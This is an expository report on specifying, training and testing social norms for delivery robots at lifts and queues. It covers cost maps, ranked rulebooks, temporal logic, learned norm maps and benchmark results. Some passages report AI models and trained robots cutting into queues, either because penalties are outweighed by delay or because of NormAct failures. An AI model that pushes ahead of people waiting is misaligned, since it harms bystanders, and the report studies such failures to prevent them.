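minimise f(x), subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0

At a lift, let *n*(*t*) be the number of people still getting out at time *t*, and let *b*(*t*) be 1 if the robot is in the doorway or the lift and 0 if it isn't. "Let people out first" then becomes

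b(t) × n(t) ≤ 0 at every time t

Neither number can be negative, so one of them must always be zero. Urgency can't override this rule, and it is easy to check. But if the robot is halfway through the doors when another passenger starts to leave, every action available to it, including reversing, briefly breaks the rule. The planner then finds no permitted plan, and if the robot responds by stopping, it will block the doorway.

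Engineers can instead put the rule into a cost map, a grid of the robot's surroundings in which each cell carries a penalty for being there. The planner looks for the cheapest path or position. *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes weighted penalties for social norms as long-established practice. The penalty for position *x* is

C(x) = w₁c₁(x) + … + wₘcₘ(x)

where each *c* measures how badly the position breaks one norm and each *w* is the weight of that norm. For "let people out first", *c* could be the number of people getting out, applied to every cell in the doorway.

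Suppose the weight is 10 for each person still getting out, and each second of waiting adds a penalty of 1. If two office workers need four seconds to get out, the penalty is 20 for driving in and 4 for waiting, so the robot waits. If one woman on crutches needs 15 seconds, the penalty is 10 for driving in and 15 for waiting, so the robot drives in. Its collision sensors should stop it from hitting her, but it will be in her way. A higher weight would fix this case, but a long enough delay can outweigh any penalty for driving in.

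A ranked list avoids that trade. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe one for self-driving cars. Each rule has a violation score *r*, which is 0 when the robot fully keeps the rule. If the rules have a complete order, the robot starts with the set of all possible plans, X₀, and takes the rules from the top. For each one, it keeps only the plans that break that rule least:

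Xᵢ = {x in Xᵢ₋₁ for which rᵢ(x) is smallest}

A lower rule therefore counts only among plans that do equally well on the higher ones. A delivery robot might put avoiding collisions first, letting people out second and the customer's wait third, with the second rule scored by how many seconds the robot is in somebody's way. The robot would wait for the woman on crutches whether she needed 15 seconds or 50. If it were already in the doorway, it would reverse if that would obstruct her for two seconds, compared with five for driving on and 15 for stopping. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the idea of an impossible situation, because a machine among people always has to do something, even when every option is bad.

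A strict ranking has its own weakness, which is that a tiny improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A robot might make its customer wait ten minutes to spare a passenger a tenth of a second. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold γ for what is good enough:

eᵢ(x) = max(qᵢ(x) − γᵢ, 0)

Here *q* is the risk of breaking the rule and *e* is how far *q* exceeds the threshold. All plans with a risk below the threshold count as equally good, so the robot can use the next rule to choose between them.

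The operator also has to choose how to measure risk. Suppose a robot enters as soon as the doorway looks clear, and on five trips in a hundred it blocks an unseen passenger for 20 seconds. The average delay is only one second per trip, but the average over the worst 5% of trips, called conditional value at risk, is 20 seconds, which is closer to what the blocked passengers experience. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on an artificial problem and a simulated motorway merge, which doesn't show that it would work well in a lift lobby. Still, a ranked list with thresholds seems the best of these forms for boarding, because it protects the people getting out and gives the robot a way to act after it has made a mistake.

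### Rules in formal logic

"Let people out first" is about the order of events, which temporal logic can state exactly. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a similar rule for a vacuum-cleaning robot, which should not talk to people while they are speaking:

∀h. G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)))

The symbol ∀h means "for every h", G means "at all future times", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot is *r*. In words, whenever there is a human, the robot does not talk until that human is not talking. The boarding rule has the same shape:

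∀h. G (leaving(h) → (¬enter(r) U ¬leaving(h)))

In standard temporal logic, "A until B" also requires B to happen eventually, which isn't obvious from the English wording. If a passenger stood in the doorway forever, the robot would break the rule by waiting. Engineers can avoid this problem by using a weaker "until" without that requirement.

The vacuum cleaner has four weighted norms: keeping rooms clean (1), not interrupting (5), avoiding damage to itself (200) and not letting humans get injured (40,000). When no behaviour can satisfy all four, the chance of full obedience is zero whatever the robot does, so maximising that chance gives no guidance. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm temporarily, with a penalty for each time step proportional to the norm's weight. Ignoring the discount for later steps, 200 steps of risking damage carry the same penalty as one step of risking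 an injury. The weights are therefore still penalties, although very unequal ones. They tested the method only in a simulated home.

Deontic logic, the logic of duties, has separate symbols for what is obligatory (**O**), permitted (**P**) and forbidden (**F**). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on the subject, gives queuing as an example of a social norm. With these symbols, Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict between two duties φ and ψ as

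**O**φ ∧ **O**ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

which means that both are obligatory but they are not possible together (∧ is "and", ◇ is "possible"). In standard deontic logic, one such conflict implies that everything is obligatory, so a program that reasoned this way would need some means of containing the damage.

Logicians disagree about whether temporal logic can express duties. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that it may be unsuitable, using a paradox about what follows once somebody has broken a duty. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox arises from translating "obligatory" as "always true", which is only one possible translation. The reply seems right, but the paradox points to a practical mistake. An engineer who writes only that the robot is never in a passenger's way has not specified what it should do when it is in the way.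 The specification needs a second rule for that case, such as clearing the doorway within five seconds.

Formal rules can also guide a language model. *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (Wang, Ike and colleagues, 2025) gave a model social norms as logical statements and made it reason through them in steps. The robot reached its destination more often and broke fewer norms, especially in crowds.

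### Nine maps for one lift

Racca and colleagues at Naver made the most detailed attempt to write down the norms of waiting for a lift. They divided a five-metre square in front of the robot into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each about eight centimetres wide. They then drew nine "feature maps", each scoring every cell from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) on one norm or practical need.

| Feature map | Where the robot scores badly |
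|---|---|
| Personal space | Close to people, especially in front of or behind them |
| Not standing behind people | Just behind somebody's back |
| Keeping the doors clear | In front of the entrance |
| Keeping the call buttons clear | Near the buttons |
| Respecting people's space | Between people and the lift they are waiting for |
| Showing that it wants to go first | Far from the edge of the space between the group and the lift |
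| Yielding to everyone | Closer to the lift than the person furthest from it |
| Boarding quickly | Far from the lift |
| Seeing inside | Where it has no view into the lift |

The map for yielding to everyone uses a smooth step:

F = 1 / (1 + e^(φ(d₀ − d)))

where *d* is the robot's distance from the lift, *d*₀ is the distance of the furthest person, and φ sets how sharp the step is. If φ is 4 per metre, a number chosen here for illustration, a robot half a metre behind the furthest person scores 0.88 and one half a metre ahead scores 0.12. Racca and colleagues tuned such settings by hand.

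Some of the norms conflict. The best view into a lift is from directly in front of the doors, but a robot standing there blocks people coming out. A good view also helps bystanders, because a robot that quickly sees that the lift is full can give up on boarding without delaying anyone. People often stand in front of the doors too and rely on stepping aside quickly, which some robots can't do.

Such maps are hard to combine, as the following invented numbers show. A robot can wait in front of the doors, beside them, or in a corner by the call buttons.

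| Norm (invented scores) | In front | To one side | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the doors clear | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| See inside | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Respect personal space | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Don't stand behind people | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Keep the buttons clear | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **0.7** | **0.38** |

Averaging the scores puts the robot in front of the doors, because four perfect scores outweigh one complete failure. The side position wins only if the norm about the doors counts more than 1.7 times as much as each of the others. Adding five more norms with the same pattern of scores would raise that threshold to nearly 3.9, so a weight that worked before could fail without anyone changing it.

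If the robot must score full marks on every norm, it has nowhere to stand, because each position falls short on at least one. With a minimum of 0.7 on every norm, it can stand at the side, but a minimum of 0.8 again rules out every position. If the norms are strictly ranked with the doors first, the robot stands in the corner, where it can't see inside and gets in the way of the buttons. If 0.7 is good enough for the doors, the side and the corner both pass, and the robot stands at the side because that position scores better on the next norm, seeing inside.

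### Learning how to combine the norms

Racca and colleagues found that on their real maps, too, requiring every norm or averaging them often left no acceptable area. They therefore trained a model to learn from experts how to combine the norms. Software generated 125 lift lobbies with up to six people, placing them at random and rejecting implausible positions, such as inside a wall or too far from the rest of their group. A sociologist and an interaction designer marked where the robot could acceptably wait to let others go first, and where it could wait to go first itself. Each marking took about two minutes, so marking all 125 lobbies once for each purpose would take a little over eight hours.

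The two experts, who study these norms professionally, both marked 50 of the scenes. Their agreement was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed a fair amount about where a robot should stand.

The largest model was a U-Net, a network that marks regions of an image, cut down to about 27,000 parameters because bigger versions fitted the training scenes and failed on others. Racca and colleagues compared its areas with the experts' using the Jaccard index:

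J = area marked by both / area marked by either

The next table gives average scores on 15 new scenes generated like the training ones (familiar), 67 with more people and different lifts (unfamiliar), and 13 recreated from video of a real lobby. "Basic maps" show only walls, people, the lift and its buttons. The MLP is a smaller network that evaluates one cell at a time, and "all norms" is an untrained rule that accepts a cell only if its lowest score is high enough.

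| Purpose and method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding: all norms | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.147 |
| Yielding: U-Net, basic maps | 0.059 | 0.128 | 0.045 |
| Yielding: U-Net, norm maps | 0.413 | 0.309 | 0.318 |
| Yielding: MLP, norm maps | 0.362 | 0.316 | 0.400 |
| Going first: all norms | 0.136 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| Going first: U-Net, basic maps | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Going first: U-Net, norm maps | 0.220 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
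| Going first: MLP, norm maps | 0.192 | 0.206 | 0.171 |

Without the norm maps, the models learned little more than to wait where nobody was standing. Racca and colleagues aimed for a score of 0.4. They write that every trained model reached it for yielding, but in their results only the U-Net on familiar scenes and the MLP on real scenes did.

Low overlap doesn't always mean a bad position. The acceptable areas for going first are small, so a slight shift greatly reduces the overlap. Shifting a one-metre square sideways by 25 centimetres leaves an overlap of 0.6 with its original position, but the same shift leaves a half-metre square with only 0.33. The robot also needs only one good spot within the area.

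An expert's inspection of 30 scenes shows the mistakes more clearly. When the robot was supposed to go first, the MLP included places that signalled yielding in 16 scenes, and the U-Net did so in nine. When the robot was supposed to yield, each model included places that signalled priority in eight. A robot in one of those places would mislead people about what it was going to do. In another scene, the expert preferred the U-Net's area to their own marking because it gave a better view into the lift. In one cramped lobby where the robot was to go first, the expert had also knowingly marked a spot in front of the doors, which the U-Net avoided.

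The 13 real scenes had at most four people each, and the researchers rebuilt them by hand in a simulator, so the test left out most of the errors a robot's cameras would make. The results support writing norms as maps more strongly than they support leaving the final choice to a network. Nobody can find out why the robot stood in the way by reading the network's 27,000 parameters. Racca and colleagues suggest filtering the model's choices through any non-negotiable norms.

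### Who should write the rules?

Naver's rules came from its own researchers, which is reasonable for an experiment but less so for a public station. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, recommend involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. Their rules take the form "when … then … unless", which people can read without knowing how to program. A lift rule might be:

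*When the doors open, then enter, unless people are getting out, then wait, unless staff wave the robot in, then enter.*

If both exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. However, some formal systems treat "unless" as "or". A robot that enters while people are getting out would then satisfy "enter unless people are getting out", because one of the two alternatives is true. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by rewriting such rules as conditions checked in order: if nobody is getting out, enter; otherwise, if staff are not waving, wait; otherwise, enter.

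Rules that look sensible separately can also clash. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule forbids it to call for four minutes if a person who has fallen refuses help. If the alarm sounds a minute after the refusal, the robot can't obey both. Calinescu and colleagues found the clash with automatic checks and suggest shortening the ban to one minute. An exception for fire would be easier to explain to the person who has fallen. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that lets people from different professions write such rules and check them for conflicts, gaps and excessive strictness. At a busy lift, a rule that the robot must always yield could fail the strictness check.

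Checks can't determine whose interests should come first. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities after public debate and leave developers to settle the rest. For lifts and queues, a regulator could set the highest priorities, such as not obstructing people or accessible routes, and specify who may certify an errand as urgent. It wouldn't need to decide where a robot waits in a particular lobby.

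A building's operator is well placed to write the queue and boarding rules, since it already sets the order at boarding gates and on hospital lifts. But an operator that earns money from deliveries has a reason to favour its robots, so it should publish its rules and consult the people who wait beside the robots, including disabled passengers. The manufacturer should state what the robot can detect, because a rule about people getting out is of little use if the software can't distinguish them from people standing near the doors.

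Written rules may also change the customs they describe. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) lists norm change caused by technology as one of the problems with robots that follow norms. People in Naver's lift lobby followed the order of arrival only loosely, and a robot that followed it exactly might make them stricter with one another.

### Rules for different places and hours

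Engineers can reuse a rule if they keep it separate from the place where it applies. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, write norms about roles and objects, then link these to the people and things in a particular setting. In their notation, the boarding rule would be

before((passenger, leaves, vehicle), (robot, enters, vehicle))

The same rule applies in an office, where "vehicle" is linked to the lift, and on a platform, where it is linked to the train.

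Other rules differ from place to place. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) notes that neither side of a path is better in itself, so the robot has to follow the local custom. Censi and colleagues suggest a base list of rules with regional additions. Adding a rule at the bottom of the list never reverses a choice that the existing rules settle, but adding one higher up can. A hospital that wants patients on beds to board before everyone else needs that rule near the top, so it should recheck the whole list after adding it.

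Rules can also depend on the time of day. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, includes a rule against using speakers after 10 p.m. An office might similarly have its robots yield to everyone during the lunch rush and keep their turn the rest of the day. People at the doors would need to know which rule applied, so a few fixed periods posted on a sign would work better than priorities that software adjusts every minute.

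Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, propose putting lasting rules in a cost map and time-dependent ones in temporal logic. They present this as a theoretical design for outdoor robots. The split would also suit a lift, where the call buttons stay in one place but people get out for only a few seconds.

### What should the robot do when no rule fits?

No list of rules will cover every situation, such as a wedding party in the lobby or a child sitting in the lift doorway. In such cases the robot should give up its turn and, if it can do so safely, move slowly to a place where it obstructs nobody rather than stop where it is. This usually means missing one lift.

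*LUDIUS* requires robots to ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo if it were wrong. Boarding a crowded lift is one such action, because the robot may be unable to get out until the next floor. When everyone is politely waiting for everyone else, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* suggests having the robot propose that the person enter first.

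A robot can ask bystanders for simple help, such as pressing a lift button, but they shouldn't have to settle a dispute about who goes first. *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, by Arlt, Reister and colleagues, describes a robot that works out whether it can use a lift alone and asks people for help if it can't.

Staff should get an immediate call if somebody may be hurt or trapped, or if the robot is blocking an exit and can't move. For lesser problems, the robot can try something first. The language described in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) has the word "otherwise" for a second response when the first runs out of time. An operator could write:

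*When the route is blocked, then clear it within 30 seconds, otherwise call staff within one minute.*

The robot should also call if a person disputes its turn and it has no room to withdraw, or if two rules at the top of its list conflict. It shouldn't call just because it has waited a long time, unless its cargo is urgent.

If each of a hundred robots made one of these calls every hour and each call took three minutes, answering them would keep five people fully occupied. An operator that can't spare those people needs to run fewer robots at busy times, or use rules that make the robots give up their turn sooner.

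## How can a robot be trained to follow these rules?

Engineers can only write down the rules they think of, but a robot can also learn suitable behaviour from examples or by trial and error. Developers use four main training methods, often in combination.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of people driving a robot | A program that steers the robot | Matching the driver's actions |
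| Inferring a reward | Recordings of people's choices | Penalties that explain those choices | Making the recorded choices look better than the alternatives |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulated crowd and a reward formula | A program that steers the robot | The highest total reward per trip |
| Asking a vision-language model | A camera image and a question | A score, an instruction or a choice of path | Matching labelled answers, if there is any extra training |

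With training, people still have to choose which drivers the robot should copy, what to reward and whose answers count as correct.

### Copying a careful driver

For imitation learning, a person drives the robot through real crowds while it records its sensor readings and the driver's commands. A network then learns to produce the driver's action *a* from the observation *o*. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, minimises the average of

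(π(o) − a)²

where π(*o*) is the action the network would choose. The formula doesn't mention queues. If the drivers always stopped behind the last person at a café counter, the network might learn to queue, or it might learn to stop three metres from that counter even when nobody is there. Good drivers also rarely end up in the middle of a queue, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one.

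Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, recorded more than 11 hours of driving on a crowded university campus and found that plain behaviour cloning wasn't good enough. They redesigned the network and its training, which cut collisions per metre to a sixth and tripled the success rate without any more data. Better design can evidently make up for a modest number of recordings. But these measures don't show whether the robot pushed in on its way to its goal.

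### Working out what people care about

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of people to estimate the penalties they seem to place on different actions. The robot then plans with those penalties, so it can handle situations that aren't in the recordings.

Suppose that people at a lift can either cut in or wait 60 seconds for the next one. A common assumption is that people usually choose the option that costs them less, but not always. If cutting in feels as bad as waiting *p* seconds, the share of people who cut in is

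P(cut in) = 1 / (1 + exp((p − 60) / τ))

where τ measures how erratic people's choices are. Let τ be 10 seconds. If 10% of people cut in, *p* is about 82. If 60% cut in, as they might on a crowded platform, *p* is about 56.

A robot that always picks the option it rates better will wait every time in the first case and cut in every time in the second, although 40% of the people there waited. A robot can therefore learn to push in every time even if only a small majority of people do so.

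The method also depends on the range of situations in the recordings. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* describes an earlier system, Performer-MPC, that had to learn a separate cost function from demonstrations for each kind of situation.

### One model for queues and conversations

Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge, who wrote *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* in 2024, wanted a single model that could deal with several kinds of scene. They left the steering to an ordinary planner and trained a network only to add penalties to its cost map. The cost of moving into a cell is then

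cost = distance + fixed obstacles + detected obstacles + social penalty

The network receives a grid covering 24 by 24 metres, which shows where people are and where the robot is going. It returns a grid of the same size with the social penalties. Around a queue, it draws the U-shaped barrier described earlier. It fills the gap between people who are talking, so the planner routes the robot round them.

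The researchers generated 500,000 artificial scenes, each with the correct penalties. Training the network on them took about half an hour on a desktop computer. In some scenes they left out the queue or added people standing alone, so that the network wouldn't put a barrier round every destination or every person. They counted a test as a success if the resulting path joined the queue properly and didn't cut through a group.

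| Test scenes | Number | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Queues only | 400 | 95.75% |
| Conversations only | 300 | 98.67% |
| Both | 300 | 97.33% |

The training queues had at most five people, but the network also handled queues of up to 15. It was much worse at unfamiliar shapes. It often failed when somebody stood more than a metre out of line, and started to fail when people were about three metres apart. It could also misclassify a group chatting near the counter as a second queue. All the training queues were straight, so these failures are unsurprising, and training on more varied scenes might fix some of them.

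The researchers also ran the system on TIAGo, a wheeled robot, which joined a queue from several directions and moved forward with it. Once the robot is in line, the person in front blocks its view of everyone else, so it remembers where it last saw each person until it can see that the spot is empty. The paper gives no success rate for these runs.

### Trial and error in a simulated crowd

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Because the training is simulated, it can make thousands of mistakes without hitting a real person. According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), typical reward formulas give points for reaching the destination and deduct them for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people.

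*HEIGHT* (2024), a system for crowded spaces, gives a typical example. The robot earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. If it comes within 25 centimetres of a person or obstacle, it loses points equal to the shortfall in metres at each time step. Smaller terms cover progress, spinning and elapsed time, but no term covers taking somebody's turn.

In the earlier example, a robot 50 centimetres wide drives through a 70-centimetre gap in a café queue, leaving 10 centimetres on either side. Under this formula it loses 0.15 points per time step, so it would have to stay that close for more than 130 steps to cancel the 20 points for reaching the counter.

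Programs don't seem to learn such norms just by getting better at their task. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes two programs trained on a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle have to get past each other. The program rewarded only for the task did poorly. The other was also rewarded for behaviour such as being predictable, and it coordinated much more like people do.

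In *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025), Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge use reinforcement learning to teach a robot to join a queue. The robot loses points whenever it crosses an invisible barrier around the people waiting. During training, the program estimates the total reward and the social penalty it can expect from each action. After training, the robot adds only the social estimate to an ordinary planner. The estimate would be useless by itself, because the easiest way to avoid social penalties is to stay away from people.

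This was a small demonstration in simulation, and the program knew exactly who was queuing. The researchers also drew the barrier themselves, so the robot learned to plan around a rule they had already worked out. They suggest learning the penalty from real encounters between people and robots instead.

### When cutting in is worth the penalty

A robot can learn to break a rule even if its reward formula includes a penalty for doing so, because a long enough delay can outweigh the penalty, as in a cost map. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each second of delay and 50 points for cutting in. If the next lift comes in 60 seconds, the robot would lose 60 points by waiting, so it learns to cut in. The training has worked correctly, because the formula makes cutting in equivalent to 50 seconds of delay. The next table shows what the robot learns with other penalties and waits.

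| Penalty for cutting in | Next lift in 30 seconds | In 60 seconds | In 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Waits | Cuts in | Cuts in |
| 100 | Waits | Waits | Cuts in |
| 200 | Waits | Waits | Waits |

With a penalty of 100, the robot behaves well in quiet periods but pushes in when the lifts are slow, which is also when other people have waited longest. An engineer who tested it only in quiet periods would miss the problem.

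A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, but it would also make the robot too cautious. The robot often can't tell whether somebody near the doors is waiting for the lift. If there is a 10% chance that boarding would mean cutting in, the expected penalty is 100 points, so the robot lets the lift go. With a 60-second wait, it gives up its turn whenever that chance is above 6%, so it might hardly ever board in a busy lobby.

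### Limiting how often the robot cuts in

An engineer can instead set a limit on how often the robot breaks the rule, such as 1% of trips, and let the training find the penalty. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, use this approach for a robot that follows a person through a crowd. They set separate limits for getting too close to other people and to obstacles. After each round of training, the program adjusts each penalty λ:

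λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − δ))

Here *J* is the measured average cost, δ is the limit and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while *J* is above the limit and falls while *J* is below it.

For the lift, let *J* be the share of trips on which the robot cuts in. Suppose the next lift takes 60 seconds on 90% of trips and 150 seconds on the rest. With a fixed penalty of 100 for cutting in, *J* is 10%. If one lift breaks down and half of all trips face the longer wait, *J* rises to 50% under the same penalty.

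With a limit of 1%, a starting penalty of 100 and η set to 20, the penalty rises by 1.8 points a round and passes 150 after 28 rounds, when the robot stops cutting in. The penalty then falls by 0.2 points a round until the robot starts again. From then on, the robot cuts in during about one round in ten, so it cuts in on an average of 1% of trips. If the engineer repeats the training with the broken lift, the penalty again settles where the average is 1%.

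Gong and colleagues prefer limits to penalties because limits have a direct meaning. An operator can discuss whether cutting in on one trip in a hundred is acceptable, but few people could predict how a robot would behave under a penalty of 137 points. However, the limit is only an average, so a hundred robots making 20 trips a day each could still cut in 20 times a day, possibly always during the lunch rush. Separate limits for busy periods would help.

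The limit also applies only to the conditions in the simulator. If a lift breaks down after training, the robot won't adjust by itself. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that neither a fixed penalty nor an adjustable one guarantees that the trained program will obey a constraint, especially in unfamiliar situations. It therefore puts the learned parts inside a planner that enforces the constraint explicitly. A delivery robot could use the same approach for rules it should never break, such as not blocking people who are getting out.

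### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Because it was trained on a huge number of pictures and documents, it may already associate a line of people with waiting one's turn. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys ways of connecting such models to a robot. The model can score possible movements, choose a path, label a map or issue commands directly.

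All of these approaches have a speed problem. A model may take from a few tenths of a second to several seconds to produce an output, but a robot among people has to update its movements about ten times a second. Many systems therefore use the model for occasional guidance and a faster program for steering.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system for the robot Spot. A planner draws three to six collision-free paths on the camera image, and a model, Qwen-2.5, picks the most considerate one. To train it, the researchers took 4,851 images from SCAND, a collection of recordings in which people drove robots around a university campus with a joystick. GPT-4o, a larger and slower model, chose the best path in each image, and Qwen-2.5 learned to give the same answers. Those answers may differ from what the people in a queue would consider polite.

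The researchers tested the robot three times in each of four staged scenes, including a queue at a vending machine. In the queue scene, it reached its goal without entering the space between the people waiting. One older planner spent about 20 of its 47 seconds in that space. ViNT, a navigation model whose training data included SCAND, tried to go round the line and got stuck against a wall. It also spent zero seconds in the queue, so a low intrusion time means little unless the robot reaches its goal.

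Twelve runs are too few to show how reliable the system is. It uses only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue when that end is out of view. Part of its success came from predicting where people would walk. In a separate test, 39% of candidate paths crossed a group when the planner made no predictions, compared with 9% when it predicted 2.4 seconds ahead.

*SocialNav* (2025), by Guo, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, describes the largest training effort among these systems. Its model learned from seven million samples, including routes reconstructed from internet videos, simulated trips, recordings from real robots and written explanations of navigation decisions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for keeping clear of places where it shouldn't go.

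In simulated parks, streets, offices and a campus, the new model completed 86.1% of trips, compared with 47.8% for the best earlier system. Its compliance score was 82.5, compared with 36.1, but much of that gap is because failed trips count as zero. On successful trips, the new model covered about 96% of the distance on approved ground, and the earlier one about 76%. In real streets, an office park and a shopping mall, the new model succeeded in 51 of 60 trips, compared with 37.

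These results are impressive, but "compliance" here means staying on pavements, crossings and paths, so a robot that jumped queues could still get a perfect score.

### Do the models understand queues?

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models understand how people and robots move around each other, using 4,968 questions about 60 campus scenes. Each answer's score was the share of human respondents who gave the same answer. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.62, about the same as the average person (0.60). Simple hand-written rules based on people's positions scored 0.64, and always giving the most popular human answer would have scored 0.74.

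A newer test, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), does include queues. It gave models everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes and checked whether their plans respected a social rule that the instructions left out. In the queue scenes, the model had to collect a toy bear from a pick-up point where people were already lined up. It passed only if its plan took it to the end of the line first.

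GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted 50 scenes of every type. The table shows how often they followed the rule when given no reminder, a general reminder, or the specific rule.

| Situation | No reminder | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Giving priority to an elderly person | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
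| All 11 types of task | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

Without a reminder, the models pushed in or otherwise failed to queue about nine times in ten. They still failed two times in three when the instructions told them not to cut in. The drop from 35.3% to 32.0% could be due to chance, but the specific rule didn't solve the problem. The models may have had trouble working out from the rule where to stand. GPT-5.5 had the same weakness in the queue-joining test described earlier.

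Another difficulty seems to be identifying what matters in the scene. When Gemini 3 Pro received a written description of the relevant facts, such as people standing in an ordered line, its compliance across all tasks rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. A developer might therefore gain more from a good queue detector than from a longer list of rules.

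The scores may not carry over to a real robot, because the scenes are computer-generated and the models planned in large steps such as "move to this object". Newer models may do better. None of the 11 task types involves a lift or boarding a vehicle. The closest test uses Naver's expert-labelled lift lobbies, but it covers where a robot should wait, not whether it boards in turn.

Training a model specially for robots doesn't necessarily improve its social judgement. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER on real encounters between people and robots. It spotted a robot's errors better than GPT-4o-mini, an older general model, but was worse at detailed social judgements. They also warn that robots sharing one model will share its mistakes. If a hundred robots in a building misread the same kind of queue, people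 will run into the problem every day.

### What recordings and simulators leave out

Recordings show what people did, including crowding train doors and being less patient with some people than with others. Removing the rude examples helps, but somebody has to decide which ones are rude. The recordings also may not show the reason for an action. If a passenger walks past a boarding queue because staff have called them forward, a robot that copies the movement may learn to walk past queues. Guo and colleagues added reinforcement learning partly because they think copying doesn't capture the reasons behind social conventions.

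People also respond differently to a robot than to a person, as NAVER LABS Europe notes in explaining its lift research. Someone who edges towards a lift can catch another person's eye and back off with a smile, but a robot that copies only the edging forward may seem aggressive. Recordings of robots have their own bias, since a program trained on the Amsterdam encounters, for example, could learn that ignoring people works well.

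Simulated people often do little more than avoid collisions. Gong and colleagues trained their robot among 40 simulated people, including the one it followed. A standard collision-avoidance formula moved the other 39, and each received a new destination after reaching the last one. Nobody in such a crowd queues, holds a place for a friend or objects when the robot pushes in. Tests with real people can have the same limitation. In the corridor and crossing scenarios of *RESONATE* (2026), a test bed for service robots, people treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision.

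Some simulators are more lifelike. Cai and colleagues mention HuNavSim, in which simulated people can react to a robot with curiosity or fear, or block its way. Naver's researchers are working on simulated crowds that form groups and stand around. They are also working on letting robots learn when to wait, signal or step back.

For queues, a simulator would also need simulated people who object when a robot pushes in. Milgram's figures on who objects to an intruder are a starting point, but they come from New Yorkers reacting to a human. Researchers would have to record robots in real queues to find out how often people object to a robot, and whether they speak up, block its way or just feel annoyed.

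## How could compliance be tested and audited?

A building manager choosing a delivery robot can easily find out how fast it drives and how many trips it completes, but it is much harder to find out whether it will wait its turn at the lift. Few of the usual robotics measures cover norm compliance, meaning how well a robot follows the social rules of its surroundings, so compliance needs its own measures.

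### What researchers measure now

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* sets out eight principles for robots among people: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding others, proactivity and behaviour that suits the context. Social competency means following local norms, so it includes taking turns. The guidelines recommend screening out bad navigation programs in simulation, then testing the rest with people and validated questionnaires. They also recommend reporting the spread of results, because an average can hide a few very bad encounters.

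The guidelines suggest 19 measures that a computer can calculate, such as collisions, path length and the smallest distance to a person, but none of them records who arrived first. The guidelines also describe a scene in which a robot enters a room while somebody is leaving, and a close variant involving a lift. Ideally, the robot lets the person out. An assessor who staged this scene would see whether the robot pushed in, but would have to devise a way to score it.

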